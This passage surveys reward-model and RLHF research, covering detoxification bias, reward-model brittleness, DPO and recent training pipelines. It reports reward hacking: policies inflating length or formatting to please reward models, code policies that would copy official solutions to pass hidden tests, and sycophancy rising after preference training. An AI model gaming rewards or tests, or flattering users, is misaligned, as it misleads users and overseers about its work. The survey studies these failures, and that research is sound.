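A spurious cue can make a classifier greatly overestimate toxicity. For example, if 10% of training comments are toxic, but 60% of comments containing "gay" are, a classifier that weighs each word separately would add log(0.6/0.4) − log(0.1/0.9), or 2.6, to the log odds of any text with that word. This would raise the estimated probability that a friendly sentence containing the word is toxic from 5% to 42%.

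Xu and colleagues detoxified a 345-million-parameter GPT-2 in four ways, including PPLM and GeDi, and then computed its perplexity on harmless tweets. PPLM multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on tweets in what the researchers call White-Aligned English, and by 4.3 on tweets that mentioned a minority. They also compared tweets in African-American English with equivalents in White-Aligned English. Before detoxification, GPT-2's perplexity was about three times as high on the African-American English versions. The ratio rose to almost 400 as they increased GeDi's strength.

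That last figure comes from an extreme setting, and perplexity grows exponentially with the average loss. Perplexity also measures how well a model predicts existing tweets, not how well it writes. The researchers therefore had crowdworkers compare 30-token continuations with those of the original GPT-2, using 50 openings in each dialect. All the methods reduced toxicity, but quality fell more for African-American openings, where the detoxified models often changed the subject. Crowdworkers preferred GeDi for staying on topic only half as often with these openings as with the others. Some crowdworkers may have been unfamiliar with the dialect, which would make their ratings of style and fluency less reliable.

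Welbl's group found similar harm from filtering the training data. Their original model predicted Wikipedia sentences about actresses and actors equally well, but filtering worsened its predictions more for actresses. Among ethnic groups, the original model predicted sentences about Hispanic Americans best, and filtering worsened those predictions most. Detoxification therefore created new biases as well as enlarging old ones.

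The automatic scores could also exaggerate differences between dialects. After filtering, Perspective flagged toxic continuations for 22% of African-American tweets used as prompts and 14% of White-Aligned ones. Human ratings of 100 continuations per dialect showed no clear difference.

Welbl and colleagues proved that an output filter can do serious harm while barely raising prediction loss. If a filter accepts every text with a probability of at least ε, the loss on a text of n tokens rises by at most −log(ε)/n per token. For example, if a filter makes 100-token texts about actresses a hundred times rarer, the loss on them rises by only log(100)/100, or 0.046 per token, from an original loss of about 3.4. Although a large rise in loss is good evidence of bias, a filter can also be biased when the rise is small.

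### Sensitivity to settings and seeds

GeDi's default strength was 30. At that setting, Xu's group got nearly infinite perplexity on the tweets, so they lowered the strength to 0.3 for their main comparison. A strength that works well for generation can make a model useless for predicting text written by people, and comparisons between methods depend heavily on such choices.

Changing only the random seed can also have a large effect. *Persuasion Index* (2026) fine-tuned RoBERTa, a text classifier from 2019, ten times on the same data. Accuracy averaged 0.70 with a standard deviation of 0.14. On another dataset, one of the ten runs never correctly identified a positive example. A steering experiment that uses a single classifier may therefore succeed or fail by luck.

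Reinforcement learning adds its own instability. Ziegler and colleagues, for example, got different divergences from runs with the same KL penalty. In *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing*, Ramamurthy, Ammanabrolu and colleagues (2023) suspected that the huge number of possible tokens was a main cause. Their algorithm, NLPO, keeps a recent copy of the policy and restricts the policy to the smallest set of tokens that holds most of the copy's probability. They found it more stable than ordinary PPO in automatic and human evaluations.

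### Why reward models lose accuracy as the policy moves

A reward model can fail in the same way when the policy starts to write new kinds of text. Suppose the base model's summaries are 20 to 40 words long, and people usually prefer the longer of two because it covers more of the story. A reward model that adds 0.1 points per word predicts their choices well. So does one that stops adding points at 50 words. The comparisons can't show which is right, because they include no summaries over 50 words. If the policy starts to write 200-word summaries, the two models' scores differ by 15 points.

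Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, measured this with 25 reward models that differed only in their seeds, using five seeds for pretraining and, for each of these, five for fine-tuning on comparisons. The largest models, with 3 billion parameters, had nearly the same accuracy at predicting people's choices between Reddit summaries, with an average of 71.4% and a standard deviation of 0.8 points.

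When two reward models with different pretraining seeds each picked the best of 16 new summaries, they disagreed more than half the time. Some of these disagreements could be near ties, but models with other pretraining seeds also gave the winning summaries much lower scores than the model that had picked them. Training a policy on one of the reward models made the reward models disagree more, especially when the KL penalty was weak.

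Three of the remedies for reward hacking also apply here:

| Remedy | Effect on the 200-word summaries | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh labels | People compare them, and the reward model learns from the result | Cost and delay |
| Ensemble of reward models | Disagreement between the models lowers or moderates the score | Fails when all the models make the same mistake |
| KL penalty | The policy is less likely to write them | Leaves the reward wrong and also discourages real improvements |

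Only fresh labels add information about the new texts, and they seem to have helped Ziegler's summarizers but not the style policies.

A KL penalty also relies on the policy starting close to the texts people compared, which isn't always the case. In the dialogue data that Eisenstein and colleagues used, a different model with 52 billion parameters had written the responses. Their much smaller policy could therefore write text unlike those responses even before reinforcement learning began.

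The lowest or median score in an ensemble is meaningful only if the models share a zero point, which the comparison loss does not set. Eisenstein's group therefore added a small penalty to keep the sum of each pair's scores close to zero.

In one test, either a single reward model or an ensemble of five picked the best of 64 summaries of Reddit posts. A larger reward model scored the chosen summary higher than an ordinary sample 85.3% of the time for the single model, 87.3% for ensembles with different fine-tuning seeds, and 90% for ensembles with different pretraining seeds. Models with different pretraining seeds make more varied mistakes, but producing them requires pretraining several times.

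All the reward models in an ensemble made some of the same mistakes. Because they extrapolated in the same direction, their agreement looked like certainty. In the dialogue data, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected responses were lists. After training on an ensemble, about half of the policy's answers were lists. The Reddit summaries doubled in length.

The amount of reward hacking detected also depended on the evaluator. The larger reward model, trained on the same comparisons as the ensembles, detected less than PaLM 2, a general language model that had not trained on them.

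### Rewording, dialect and style in newer reward models

Reward models have improved greatly since these experiments, but many of their benchmark scores are fragile. Wu and colleagues tested ten leading models on RewardBench, a collection of response pairs in which one response is known to be better. They made 28 kinds of change that should not affect the ranking, such as paraphrases, typos and extra quotation marks. Some changes reduced accuracy to below chance. Among the seven models that output a score directly, the best one lost first place under 18 of the 28 changes.

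In RewardBench's mathematics problems, every correct solution put its final answer in a box, and every incorrect one put it under an "Answer" heading. This caused the mathematics result, because reward models could score well by recognizing the box.

As a remedy, the researchers trained a reward model to give similar scores to a response y and its paraphrase y′. For a human rating s, the loss was

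(r(y) − s)² + 10 × (r(y) − r(y′))²

| RewardBench section | Standard, original | Standard, changed | Paraphrase-trained, original | Paraphrase-trained, changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% | 78.3% | 90.5% | 82.6% |
| Difficult chat | 70.6% | 54.1% | 66.4% | 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% | 75.3% | 78.9% | 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6% | 65.9% | 84.9% | 69.1% |

Paraphrase training also helped with other kinds of change, but it lowered accuracy on the original pairs. On safety, it made the model worse on both versions.

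The dialect problem in toxicity classifiers also persisted in reward models. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) used rules to translate 1,843 RewardBench items into African-American English. All 17 reward models they tested were less accurate on the translated items, by an average of 4 points, and the drop was statistically significant for 12. One model preferred a refusal when the user asked for "my partner's iPhone PIN", but preferred an answer that gave the number when the request was in the dialect.

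Every model also scored the original responses higher than the translations, perhaps partly because the translation rules produced awkward text. Native speakers had rated the method's naturalness at only 3 out of 5. When Mire and colleagues used human translations of tweets and speech, only six of the 17 models preferred the White Mainstream English version. The evidence that the models are less accurate on translated text is therefore stronger than the evidence that they generally score the dialect lower.

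Length bias has changed more than any other bias. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested reward models on school mathematics problems, each with a wrong answer and two versions of a correct answer, which averaged 171 and 477 words. An older reward model favoured the long version. Several newer ones, whose developers had curated the training data to remove this preference, penalized length so much that they sometimes preferred a wrong answer to a long correct one.

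All five models in that test penalized expressions of uncertainty. Their accuracy fell by an average of 22.6% when a correct answer began "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". Training on such a reward encourages a policy to sound certain even when it is likely to be wrong.

Fein and colleagues reduced some of these biases without retraining. As in activation steering, they found a direction for length in a reward model's activations, but they removed it before the model computed a score. This reduced length bias and lowered general accuracy only slightly, from 70.1% to 69.3%. Similar corrections worked for uncertainty but failed for agreement with the user, because they also reduced agreement when the user was right.

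Testing style separately from content makes a reward model's stylistic biases easier to find. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) describes RM-Bench as presenting correct and incorrect responses in short, long and formatted versions. A reward model that relies on style does well when the correct response is more elaborate than the incorrect one, and badly when it is plainer.

### Graders that follow written instructions

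Developers also use general language models as graders, with instructions in ordinary language, and the wording can change the verdict. *JudgeSense* (2026) points out that average agreement with people can hide this. Suppose a grader chooses between two answers and agrees with people 80% of the time under each of two wordings. If it makes its mistakes on entirely different items under each wording, the two wordings give opposite verdicts on 40% of all items.

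Averaging over several prompt wordings makes the verdicts steadier but takes more compute. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), which covers 12 datasets and six families of graders, proposes averaging only selectively. This kept 86% of the improvement in robustness with about twice the compute of a single wording, while full averaging took five times as much.

*Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) combines changes that should not affect a grader's verdict, such as new formatting, with changes that should reverse it. Both are needed because a grader that gave every answer the same score would pass a test that used only the first kind.

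### Which weaknesses shrink with size

*WorldPM* (2025) reports that preference models depended less on superficial style as they grew and trained on more data. Once the researchers corrected for style, a 72-billion-parameter model outperformed one with 7 billion.

Larger reward models also seem to agree less with users' mistakes. Fein's group tested two reward models from the same developer and model family, using only questions that each could answer correctly on its own. When the user suggested a wrong answer, the 0.6-billion-parameter model preferred it 43% of the time and the 8-billion-parameter model 24%. But a different 8-billion-parameter model did so 58% of the time, so training data and methods matter as well.

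Other weaknesses have not shrunk in the same way. Wu's group found that rewording caused similar drops in smaller and larger models, up to 70 billion parameters. In Mire's test, reward models with 1.8 and 20 billion parameters from the same family both lost 4 points on the dialect. The disagreement between Eisenstein's reward models persisted from 220 million to 3 billion parameters, though those are small by current standards.

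Creative writing remains difficult for reward models that output only a score. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) tested them on pairs of texts that differed in literary appeal but not in obvious quality. The models chose the text people preferred in 52.7% of pairs, barely above chance, and 27-billion-parameter versions did worse than 7-billion ones. Reward models that wrote out their reasoning before choosing reached 81.8%.

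## From the early methods to today's training pipelines

Post-training is everything developers do to a base model's weights before release. In 2026 it can involve millions of examples and more than ten separately trained models, but almost every component has a counterpart in the work described in earlier sections.

### A pipeline from 2026

The chip company NVIDIA documented its pipeline for a large open model in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026). It had four main steps:

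1. NVIDIA fine-tuned the base model on millions of example answers, largely written by other language models. For chat, it sampled several replies from a model called GLM-5 and kept the one that a reward model judged best.
2. It ran GRPO on a mixture of tasks, including mathematics, programming, search and chat, with 16 sampled answers to each prompt.
3. It trained more than ten specialist models, called teachers, in areas such as software engineering and office work. The chat teacher used RLHF.
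4. The main model then wrote answers of its own, and NVIDIA trained it to match the relevant teacher's token probabilities on them. The company went through steps 3 and 4 twice.

On SWE-bench Verified, the model scored 63.5% after the first step, 65.8% after the second and 71.7% at the end. On a test of finding information on the web, it scored 14.3%, 31.0% and 44.4%.

The table gives an early example of each part of such a pipeline, though not necessarily the first.

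| Part | Early example | Recent form |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised examples | Prediction training before MIXER's rewards, 2015 | Millions of answers, largely written by models |
| Reward model | PARADISE's satisfaction formula, 1997; comparisons of robot clips, 2017 | A language model that reasons before it scores |
| Policy optimization | REINFORCE, 1992; its use with BLEU and ROUGE, 2015 | GRPO and its relatives |
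| Anchoring to a reference model | Sequence Tutor's frozen copy, 2017 | A weak KL penalty, or none |
| Sampling and filtering | Best-of-n selection in the PPLM tests, 2019 | Rejection sampling of training examples |
| Safety classifiers | Detoxification of GPT-2, 2020 | Filters that can stop a response midway |
| Program-checked rewards | Points won in a negotiation game, 2017 | Software tests and answer checkers |
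| Grading by rubric or constitution | Written instructions for labelers, 2019 | Written criteria that a model applies |

Between 2021 and 2023, several projects joined these parts into general assistants.

### InstructGPT's three stages

Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors and trained GPT-3 in three stages, starting by fine-tuning it on the contractors' own answers to about 13,000 prompts.

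For the second stage, contractors ranked between four and nine of the models' answers to each of 33,000 prompts. A single ranking of nine answers gave 36 pairwise comparisons. The researchers trained a 6-billion-parameter reward model on these comparisons with the Bradley–Terry loss. They avoided a 175-billion-parameter reward model because its training could be unstable.

In the third stage, they trained the policy with PPO on another 31,000 prompts, which needed no human labels. They applied the KL penalty at every token, using the fine-tuned model from the first stage as the reference. This training made the model worse at some standard language tasks, so they also kept training it to predict the original pretraining text. Lewis's group had similarly mixed two kinds of training to keep its negotiating agents' English from degrading.

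Labelers preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons (±3 points), and in 71% when GPT-3's prompt included examples of good answers. On tasks where the answer should use only information from the prompt, InstructGPT made something up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

Ziegler's group had warned against testing a policy with the same labelers who trained it. Ouyang and colleagues therefore also had contractors who had produced no training data judge the outputs, and these contractors preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate as the training labelers. This rules out a reward that fits only the training labelers' habits. It is weaker evidence about people in general, because both groups came from the same hiring services.

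### LaMDA's candidate replies

Google's dialogue model LaMDA, also from 2022, was trained on human judgments without reinforcement learning. According to *Bridging the Gap*, crowd workers talked with the model and labeled whether each reply was sensible, specific, interesting and safe. Google then fine-tuned LaMDA to write the good replies and to predict the labels.

In use, LaMDA generated several candidate replies, discarded any whose predicted safety was below a threshold, and ranked the rest by predicted quality. For example, if three candidates have safety scores of 0.99, 0.95 and 0.60 and quality scores of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, a system with a safety threshold of 0.9 removes the third and returns the second.

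This is best-of-n sampling with a safety classifier that filters the candidates first. Developers can change the classifier's threshold without retraining. LaMDA also used one network both to write responses and to judge them. Ziegler's group had tried this and failed because it had far fewer labels than training texts, whereas LaMDA could use the same annotated dialogues for both tasks.

### Anthropic's preference models and AI feedback

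Anthropic calls its reward models preference models. In 2021 its researchers had too few human comparisons to train large preference models well, so they first trained the models on votes from sites such as Reddit and Stack Overflow. *Bridging the Gap* reports that this first step improved models with more than a billion parameters, but the benefit often shrank as the researchers added more human comparisons.

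In 2022, researchers collected separate judgments of helpfulness and harmlessness and found a trade-off between the two. A refusal, for example, is usually harmless but rarely helpful.

Later that year Anthropic introduced Constitutional AI, in which a language model supplies the judgments about harm. Kirk and colleagues explain that people write the constitution and the model applies it through its feedback during training. Given two responses and a written principle, the model chooses the response that follows the principle better. Anthropic then trains a preference model on these choices, much as it would on human choices. *Bridging the Gap* reports that this made the model more harmless without making it less helpful.

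A constitution is easier to inspect and revise than thousands of separate human choices. But the reward now depends on how a model interprets the constitution's text, and such a model's judgments can change when the wording changes (see the section on brittleness).

### Direct preference optimization

In May 2023 Rafailov and colleagues published direct preference optimization (DPO), which removes the separate reward model. It starts from the tilted distribution, the best policy π under a KL penalty with reference model ρ:

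π(y) = ρ(y) × e^(r(y)/β) / Z

Solving this equation for the reward gives

r(y) = β × log( π(y) / ρ(y) ) + β × log Z

Every policy is therefore the optimum for some reward, and that reward can be read off from the policy's own probabilities, apart from the term with Z. Nobody can compute Z, because it is a sum over all possible texts. But it is the same for every answer to a given prompt, so it cancels when one answer's reward is subtracted from another's. The Bradley–Terry model needs only this difference:

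P(A preferred to B) = σ( β × log(π(A)/ρ(A)) − β × log(π(B)/ρ(B)) )

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The loss is −log of this probability when a person has chosen A. It has an ordinary gradient, so training needs neither REINFORCE nor any new samples from the policy.

Suppose β = 0.1. At the start, π equals ρ, so the predicted probability is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If training makes A ten times as probable as before and B a tenth as probable, the difference in rewards is 0.1 × log 100 = 0.46. The predicted probability rises to 0.61, and the loss falls to 0.49.

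The loss would be the same if A became half as probable and B 200 times less probable, because it depends only on the ratio of the two probabilities. The policy can therefore fit the comparisons while shifting probability to texts that nobody has judged. DPO also usually learns from stored comparisons, which become less relevant as the policy changes, as Christiano's group had found in Pong.

Lambert recalls that DPO produced no clearly influential model until the autumn of 2023, when developers found that it needed a lower learning rate. It then became the usual method for open models, and some developers still use it. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) describes the training of Olmo 3, an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI. The instruction-following and reasoning versions both go through supervised fine-tuning, DPO and RLVR.

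*Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which follows Olmo 3's procedure up to the RLVR stage, used 2.1 million supervised examples and 150,000 preference pairs. The supervised set is about 160 times as large as the set of prompts in InstructGPT's first stage.

Few of these preferences come from people. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) explains that 125,000 of Olmo 3's pairs label an answer from a 32-billion-parameter model as preferred and one from a 0.6-billion-parameter model as rejected. DExperts had used a similar contrast between two models to steer decoding. Training on such pairs can teach any difference between the two models, including unwanted ones. The 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3's rate of sycophantic agreement with users more than doubled after DPO and remained high after RLVR. The rate was lower when the DPO stage used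 only pairs that a GPT model had judged.

### Reward models that reason

DPO eliminates the reward model, but some developers have made theirs more elaborate. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that the Chinese company DeepSeek checks answers with simple programs where it can. For other tasks, it has replaced reward models that output only a number with the policy itself, which grades responses against rubrics (lists of criteria). Reinforcement learning trains the policy's grading along with its answers.

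DeepSeek says this gives robust scores and needs only a small, varied set of human annotations. But a grader with the same weights as the policy may also have the same blind spots.

In *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), NVIDIA explains a similar choice by citing evidence that reward models that write out their reasoning generalize better than Bradley–Terry models and are harder to hack. NVIDIA still used human comparisons, training its grader partly on a selection from 140,000 votes by users of Arena, a website where people compare anonymous chatbots' replies.

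Reasoning did not solve reward hacking. In *Nemotron 3 Ultra*, NVIDIA reports that its policies exploited weaknesses in the reward model more often as they became more capable, especially when the reward model was smaller. NVIDIA responded by building a larger grader from the same model as the policy. The grader can also follow written principles, so NVIDIA can correct a fault between rounds of RLHF without retraining the grader.

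Rewards based on program checks also needed protection from cheating. In the software engineering tasks, the policy earned a reward if its code passed hidden tests. NVIDIA deleted later versions of the code from each task's files and blocked downloads from GitHub so that the policy could not copy the official solution.

The order of the stages is still unsettled. In December 2025, *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* recommended training on all reinforcement learning tasks at once, which it described as more stable and less prone to reward hacking than training in separate stages. By April 2026, *Nemotron 3 Super* used separate stages for software engineering and RLHF. Software engineering was too slow to mix with other tasks, and RLHF came last. Two months later, NVIDIA was training separate teachers because each area contributed too few examples to a mixed batch.

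### Anchoring, and the KL divergence as a reward

Developers also disagree about whether to keep the KL penalty (see the section on the penalty). *Focal Reward* (2026), a study of rubric-based training, used a KL coefficient of only 0.001, the same as DeepSeek-R1-Zero's. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) describes five runs that used no KL penalty or entropy bonus and relied on clipping to limit each update.

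The KL divergence has meanwhile taken on another job. In the last step of NVIDIA's pipeline, known as on-policy distillation, the main model's reward for each token is

log π_teacher(token) − log π(token)

Ziegler's penalty added β × (log ρ(token) − log π(token)) to the reward to keep the policy π close to the base model ρ. On-policy distillation uses an expression of the same form as its whole training signal, with a teacher in place of the base model.

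If the main model gives a token a probability of 0.2 and the teacher gives it 0.6, the reward is log 3, or about 1.1. If the teacher gives it 0.02, the reward is about −2.3. Each token gets its own reward, which avoids the old problem of working out which tokens were responsible for a single reward given at the end.

Like any method that uses a divergence with the policy first, this one teaches little about texts that the policy never writes. NVIDIA's main model closed 88% of the gap to its teacher on SWE-bench Verified, but only 17% on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of difficult questions in many subjects. NVIDIA attributes the smaller gain to the teacher for such questions having learned ways of reasoning that the main model rarely tried.

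*DeepSeek-V4* describes the same kind of distillation, with more than ten teachers. It replaces the mixed reinforcement learning stage at the end of the company's earlier pipeline. DeepSeek compares probabilities over the whole vocabulary, which makes the training signal less noisy. NVIDIA tried this comparison and got worse results on some tasks.

These details come from companies that publish their training recipes. Lambert notes that the developers of the most complex models have not released full details, so ChatGPT and Claude may be trained differently in important ways.

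### How the ideas travelled

The early methods reached later training pipelines most directly through the people who worked on them. Paul Christiano co-wrote the 2017 work on Atari and robots, Ziegler's paper and the InstructGPT paper. Jeffrey Wu worked on both Ziegler's paper and InstructGPT. Dario Amodei and Tom Brown, two more of Ziegler's co-authors, later helped found Anthropic, and Amanda Askell moved there after working on InstructGPT. Given these overlaps, it is unsurprising that OpenAI and Anthropic had similar methods in 2022.

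These researchers also cited people they had not worked with. Ziegler and colleagues cite the use of BLEU in translation, ROUGE in summarization, coherence rewards, Nguyen's simulated raters and Kreutzer's work with human feedback, and they say their KL constraint follows Jaques. Ouyang and colleagues write that research on feedback in dialogue, translation and other language tasks influenced the summarization projects that their own work built on.

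The original source of an idea can quickly go uncredited. *Bridging the Gap* says that Ziegler's group introduced the KL term, although that group had named its source. Some ideas also arose more than once. For example, Ziegler's group described Böhm's work on learned rewards for summaries as concurrent with its own.

Researchers released materials that let other groups copy the details of their work. Ziegler and colleagues published code for reward modelling and fine-tuning, along with small trained models and some of their human labels. Ouyang's group tested InstructGPT on Gehman's RealToxicityPrompts and found that it produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when the prompt asked for respectful text.

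Today, a learned reward can also influence a model through another model's outputs. NVIDIA trained on answers from DeepSeek's models and GLM-5, so its own models could pick up habits that other companies' rewards had produced, without anyone copying the rewards.

### Two histories of RLHF

Published histories of RLHF start in different places. Lambert begins with TAMER, a 2008 system in which people scored an agent's actions and a model learned to predict the scores. Lambert then covers Christiano's work on Atari games, a 2018 proposal that reward models could be a general method for aligning AI with human intentions, and finally GPT-2 and ChatGPT. Chaudhari and colleagues start with games and simulated robots, and ask how a method for mastering games came to work on language models.

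This history explains the comparison loss and the practice of collecting labels as the policy improves. It also explains why researchers wanted to develop a general method, since they expected AI systems to take on goals that nobody could write down.

Lambert's chapter leaves out most of the earlier experience with text, though he says it concentrates on recent work that led to ChatGPT. He lists overoptimization of reward models among the topics that important papers defined between 2019 and 2022, but Paulus had already encountered the same problem with ROUGE in 2017.

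Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023) give a longer history in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*. They trace the idea of measuring preferences to the *Port-Royal Logic* of 1662 and Jeremy Bentham's calculus of pleasure, and the optimization methods to control theory. They mainly argue that control problems usually have a definite best solution, whereas human preferences conflict and change, so methods designed for control may carry assumptions that fail for human preferences. They also point out that RLHF papers rarely mention inverse reinforcement learning, a closely related field that infers rewards from behaviour.

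The other history starts with language processing. Kirk and colleagues found no attempt to align a model with human values among the 22 papers from 2014 to 2019 in their review. These early researchers wanted translations and conversations that people would prefer, for instance with the right degree of formality, and most assumed that everyone's preferences were much the same.

The finding depends partly on how Kirk and colleagues chose the papers. They searched for keywords in titles, mainly in collections of language research, and excluded reinforcement learning in games, which leaves out Christiano's work. They also put papers that used large pretrained models in a separate group, including Ziegler's paper, which describes learning rewards for language as a key to making reinforcement learning safe for real-world tasks. So although the review shows that the older language research had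 practical aims, it can't rule out that someone in those years connected human feedback with values.

Much of the practical knowledge came from early language work, including pretraining before using a reward, mixing the reward with prediction, and testing how noisy ratings affect learning. *Bridging the Gap* adds that translation researchers trained metrics to predict human ratings, which they first used only for evaluation and later to choose among candidate translations. But nearly all of this work dealt with one task at a time, and it doesn't explain why OpenAI and Anthropic tried to cover every kind of request with a single reward model.

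The KL penalty is part of both histories, since it came from control theory but reached GPT-2 through Jaques's work on melodies and chatbots. PARADISE, which fitted a reward to people's judgments of a language system in 1997, is part of neither. It came more than a decade before Lambert's account begins and 17 years before the first papers in Kirk's review.

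## Were the early lessons forgotten?

Both histories omit PARADISE, which shows that researchers can lose track of an early idea. This matters only if not knowing about the idea led someone to train a worse model or draw a wrong conclusion.

### Three meanings of "forgotten"

When people say that a field forgot a lesson, they can mean three different things:

- Neglect: researchers knew the lesson, then stopped acting on it without deciding to.
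- Failed transmission: one community learned the lesson and another never heard of it.
- Rejection: researchers knew the lesson and gave reasons for departing from it.

Rejecting a lesson is different from forgetting it, even if the reasons for rejecting it turn out to be bad. A better literature search could keep researchers from missing an early lesson, but it takes an experiment to show that rejecting one was a mistake.

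### The argument in four premises

Anyone who claims that developers forgot a lesson, and paid for it, has to establish four things:

1. Researchers documented the lesson before 2022.
2. Later developers acted against it.
3. This made their models or their conclusions worse.
4. They did it out of ignorance, not judgment.

Each premise can be false even if the others are true. An early finding may resemble a later problem without being the same, and a developer may ignore a warning without consequence. The fourth premise is the hardest to establish because authors rarely describe what they have read. Their reference lists are the most direct evidence of this.

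### What later papers cite

*DAPO* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes an open-source system for training reasoning models. It is a useful test because it reports several of the early problems: falling entropy, gibberish in very long answers, and a training reward that often had little correlation with accuracy on separate problems. None of its 39 references is to the early work on translation or summarization, and the oldest is a 2016 paper on AI safety. It does cite the InstructGPT paper, which acknowledged the translation research.

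The list also leaves out Williams's 1992 paper on REINFORCE. DAPO's update is derived from that algorithm, and one of the 39 references describes a method called REINFORCE++, so the developers must have known about it. A missing citation therefore doesn't prove ignorance. Authors often leave out what they consider common knowledge, or cite the paper where they learned an idea instead of the one that introduced it.

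A citation also doesn't prove that an early result had much influence. Shao and colleagues, who trained Qwen on random rewards, cite Choshen's paper on translation as one of six supporting the general point that RLVR brings out abilities a model already has. The other five are from 2025. Shao and colleagues don't mention there that Choshen's group had trained a model on a constant reward. They name two papers from 2024 and 2025 that used few or noisy labels as forerunners of their own experiment. Their references don't include Kiegeland and Kreutzer's 2021 reply to Choshen.

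In their announcement, Shao and colleagues wrote, "Our findings shocked us." The 2019 result might have made them less surprised, though that gain was only 0.4 BLEU and theirs was 21 points. Yan and colleagues later credited them with first showing that models like Qwen2.5-Math improve when trained on random or incorrect rewards. This is accurate for such models, but it gives readers no reason to look for earlier work.

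Papers on entropy also tend to cite recent work. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) credits two 2025 papers with showing that RLVR can make entropy collapse. In *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues cite papers from 2024 and 2025 when they introduce the problem, though they trace the general conflict between trying new actions and repeating successful ones back to 1992. Choshen's group had measured falling entropy in a translation model in 2019.

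That older measurement is still informative. A common approximation for the effect of one training step is

change in entropy ≈ −(step size) × Cov( log π(y), A(y) )

where A, the advantage, is the reward minus a baseline. If likely answers earn more than unlikely ones, the covariance is positive and entropy falls. With a constant or random reward, the covariance is zero, so the formula predicts no change. Chen and colleagues found that entropy did change in their random-reward runs, and they point out that the formula ignores clipping and all but the first-order effects of a step. The constant-reward experiment had already exposed the missing higher-order effects. In the two-token example from the section on loss of variety, the covariance is zero, yet either draw lowers the entropy.

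Some authors do cite older work. Dymetman traces the KL penalty to control theory papers from 2005 and 2007 and then to Ziegler's group, but omits Jaques, whom Ziegler's group had named as its source. Kirk and colleagues included papers from 2014 to 2019 in their 2023 survey, partly to make sure that this research got credit, so anyone who read the survey could have found the early work.

Secrecy is another possible cause of repeated mistakes. When companies withhold their methods, outsiders have to solve the same problems again, even if nobody has forgotten the earlier lessons. DAPO reports that its first run scored 30% on a mathematics competition, compared with 47% for DeepSeek's model of the same size. Other groups had similar trouble, and DAPO suggests that DeepSeek's paper may have left out critical details.

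### Six lessons

The table applies the four premises to six lessons from earlier sections. None of the lessons clearly meets all four, though the second, on uninformative rewards, comes closest.

| Lesson | Known early | Later practice against it | Cost | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor the policy to a reference model | Yes | Common in reasoning training | Mixed | Rejected for stated reasons |
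| Compare with an uninformative reward | Yes, but disputed | Widespread until 2025 | Overstated gains | Probably failed transmission, not proved |
| Do not evaluate with the score you trained on | Yes | Less than in the early work | Small where developers test separately | Mostly kept |
| User approval is a poor proxy for quality | Partly | Yes, in GPT-4o | A withdrawn update | Misjudged, with no proof of ignorance |
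| Raters take shortcuts | Yes | Uneven | Biased reward models | Passed on within OpenAI, less reliably elsewhere |
| Task reward erodes ordinary language | Yes | Yes, in reasoning models | Reasoning that is hard to read | Learned again, and partly accepted |

### Dropping the anchor

DAPO's developers removed the KL penalty because they considered it unnecessary for training a model to reason at length. RLHF, they write, aims to change a model's behaviour without moving it far from the initial model, but a model that learns to reason at length can move very far. They understood what the penalty was for and chose to reject the penalty anyway.

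A strong penalty will hold back a policy that has to move far, but their argument doesn't show that the penalty protects nothing of value. DAPO's developers added five techniques one at a time, raising the competition score from 30% to 50%, but they did not test the penalty separately in their published comparison. They also evaluated the model only on mathematics, so they could not have detected lost knowledge in other subjects. When Hong's group tested general benchmarks, the model trained with the penalty did better (see the section on the KL penalty).

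The DAPO team did act on a related warning, that reward models are prone to reward hacking, by using a program to check answers. They cited six sources on reward hacking, mostly from AI safety research, where this warning had developed separately from the early work on summarization.

### The missing control

Choshen's constant reward was a simple test of whether the content of a reward mattered. By 2021 the result was in dispute, because Kiegeland and Kreutzer had found no benefit from a constant reward on unfamiliar text. They ran a second control, in which the model trained on its own translations with no reward. This nearly doubled the average probability of the most likely token, but BLEU stayed at 20.35. A researcher who had read both papers could reasonably have decided that such controls were no longer necessary.

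In 2025 it became clear that the early lessons had been forgotten. Shao's group lists ten papers that based their conclusions mainly on experiments with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the model that improved with almost any reward. The group then tested two recent methods on ten models. One method trains on test questions and rewards answers that match the model's own majority answer. The other trains on a single problem with a correct solution. Both greatly improved Qwen models but, with few exceptions, did little for Llama and OLMo models.

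Even on Qwen alone, a random-reward run would have made the gain from one example look less remarkable. Training on one correct example raised the MATH-500 score by 26.0 points, but random rewards, which carry no information about correct answers, raised it by 21.4. The 4.6-point difference may not be reliable, given how much results varied between runs.

Chandak, Goel and Prabhu object that another baseline is missing. If reinforcement learning improves reasoning, they argue, the trained model should at least beat the original model given a few worked examples in its prompt, which requires no training. They count Shao's paper among those that omit this comparison, even though Shao's group had revived a different control.

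This lesson meets the first three premises fairly well, but the evidence that researchers didn't know about it is indirect. They couldn't have reused the 2019 control unchanged, because a constant reward has no effect in GRPO. Someone had to recognize the principle behind the control and replace the constant with random numbers. Few people working on reasoning models probably knew the translation paper well enough to do this, but none of them has said so.

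### Scores, users and raters

Developers have mostly learned not to judge a model by the score it was trained to maximize. After the early failures with BLEU and ROUGE, the groups that trained on human feedback had people judge the results. DAPO tested its model on separate competition problems, running each 32 times, instead of relying on the training reward, which was only weakly linked to accuracy. The paper attributes that weak link to overfitting.

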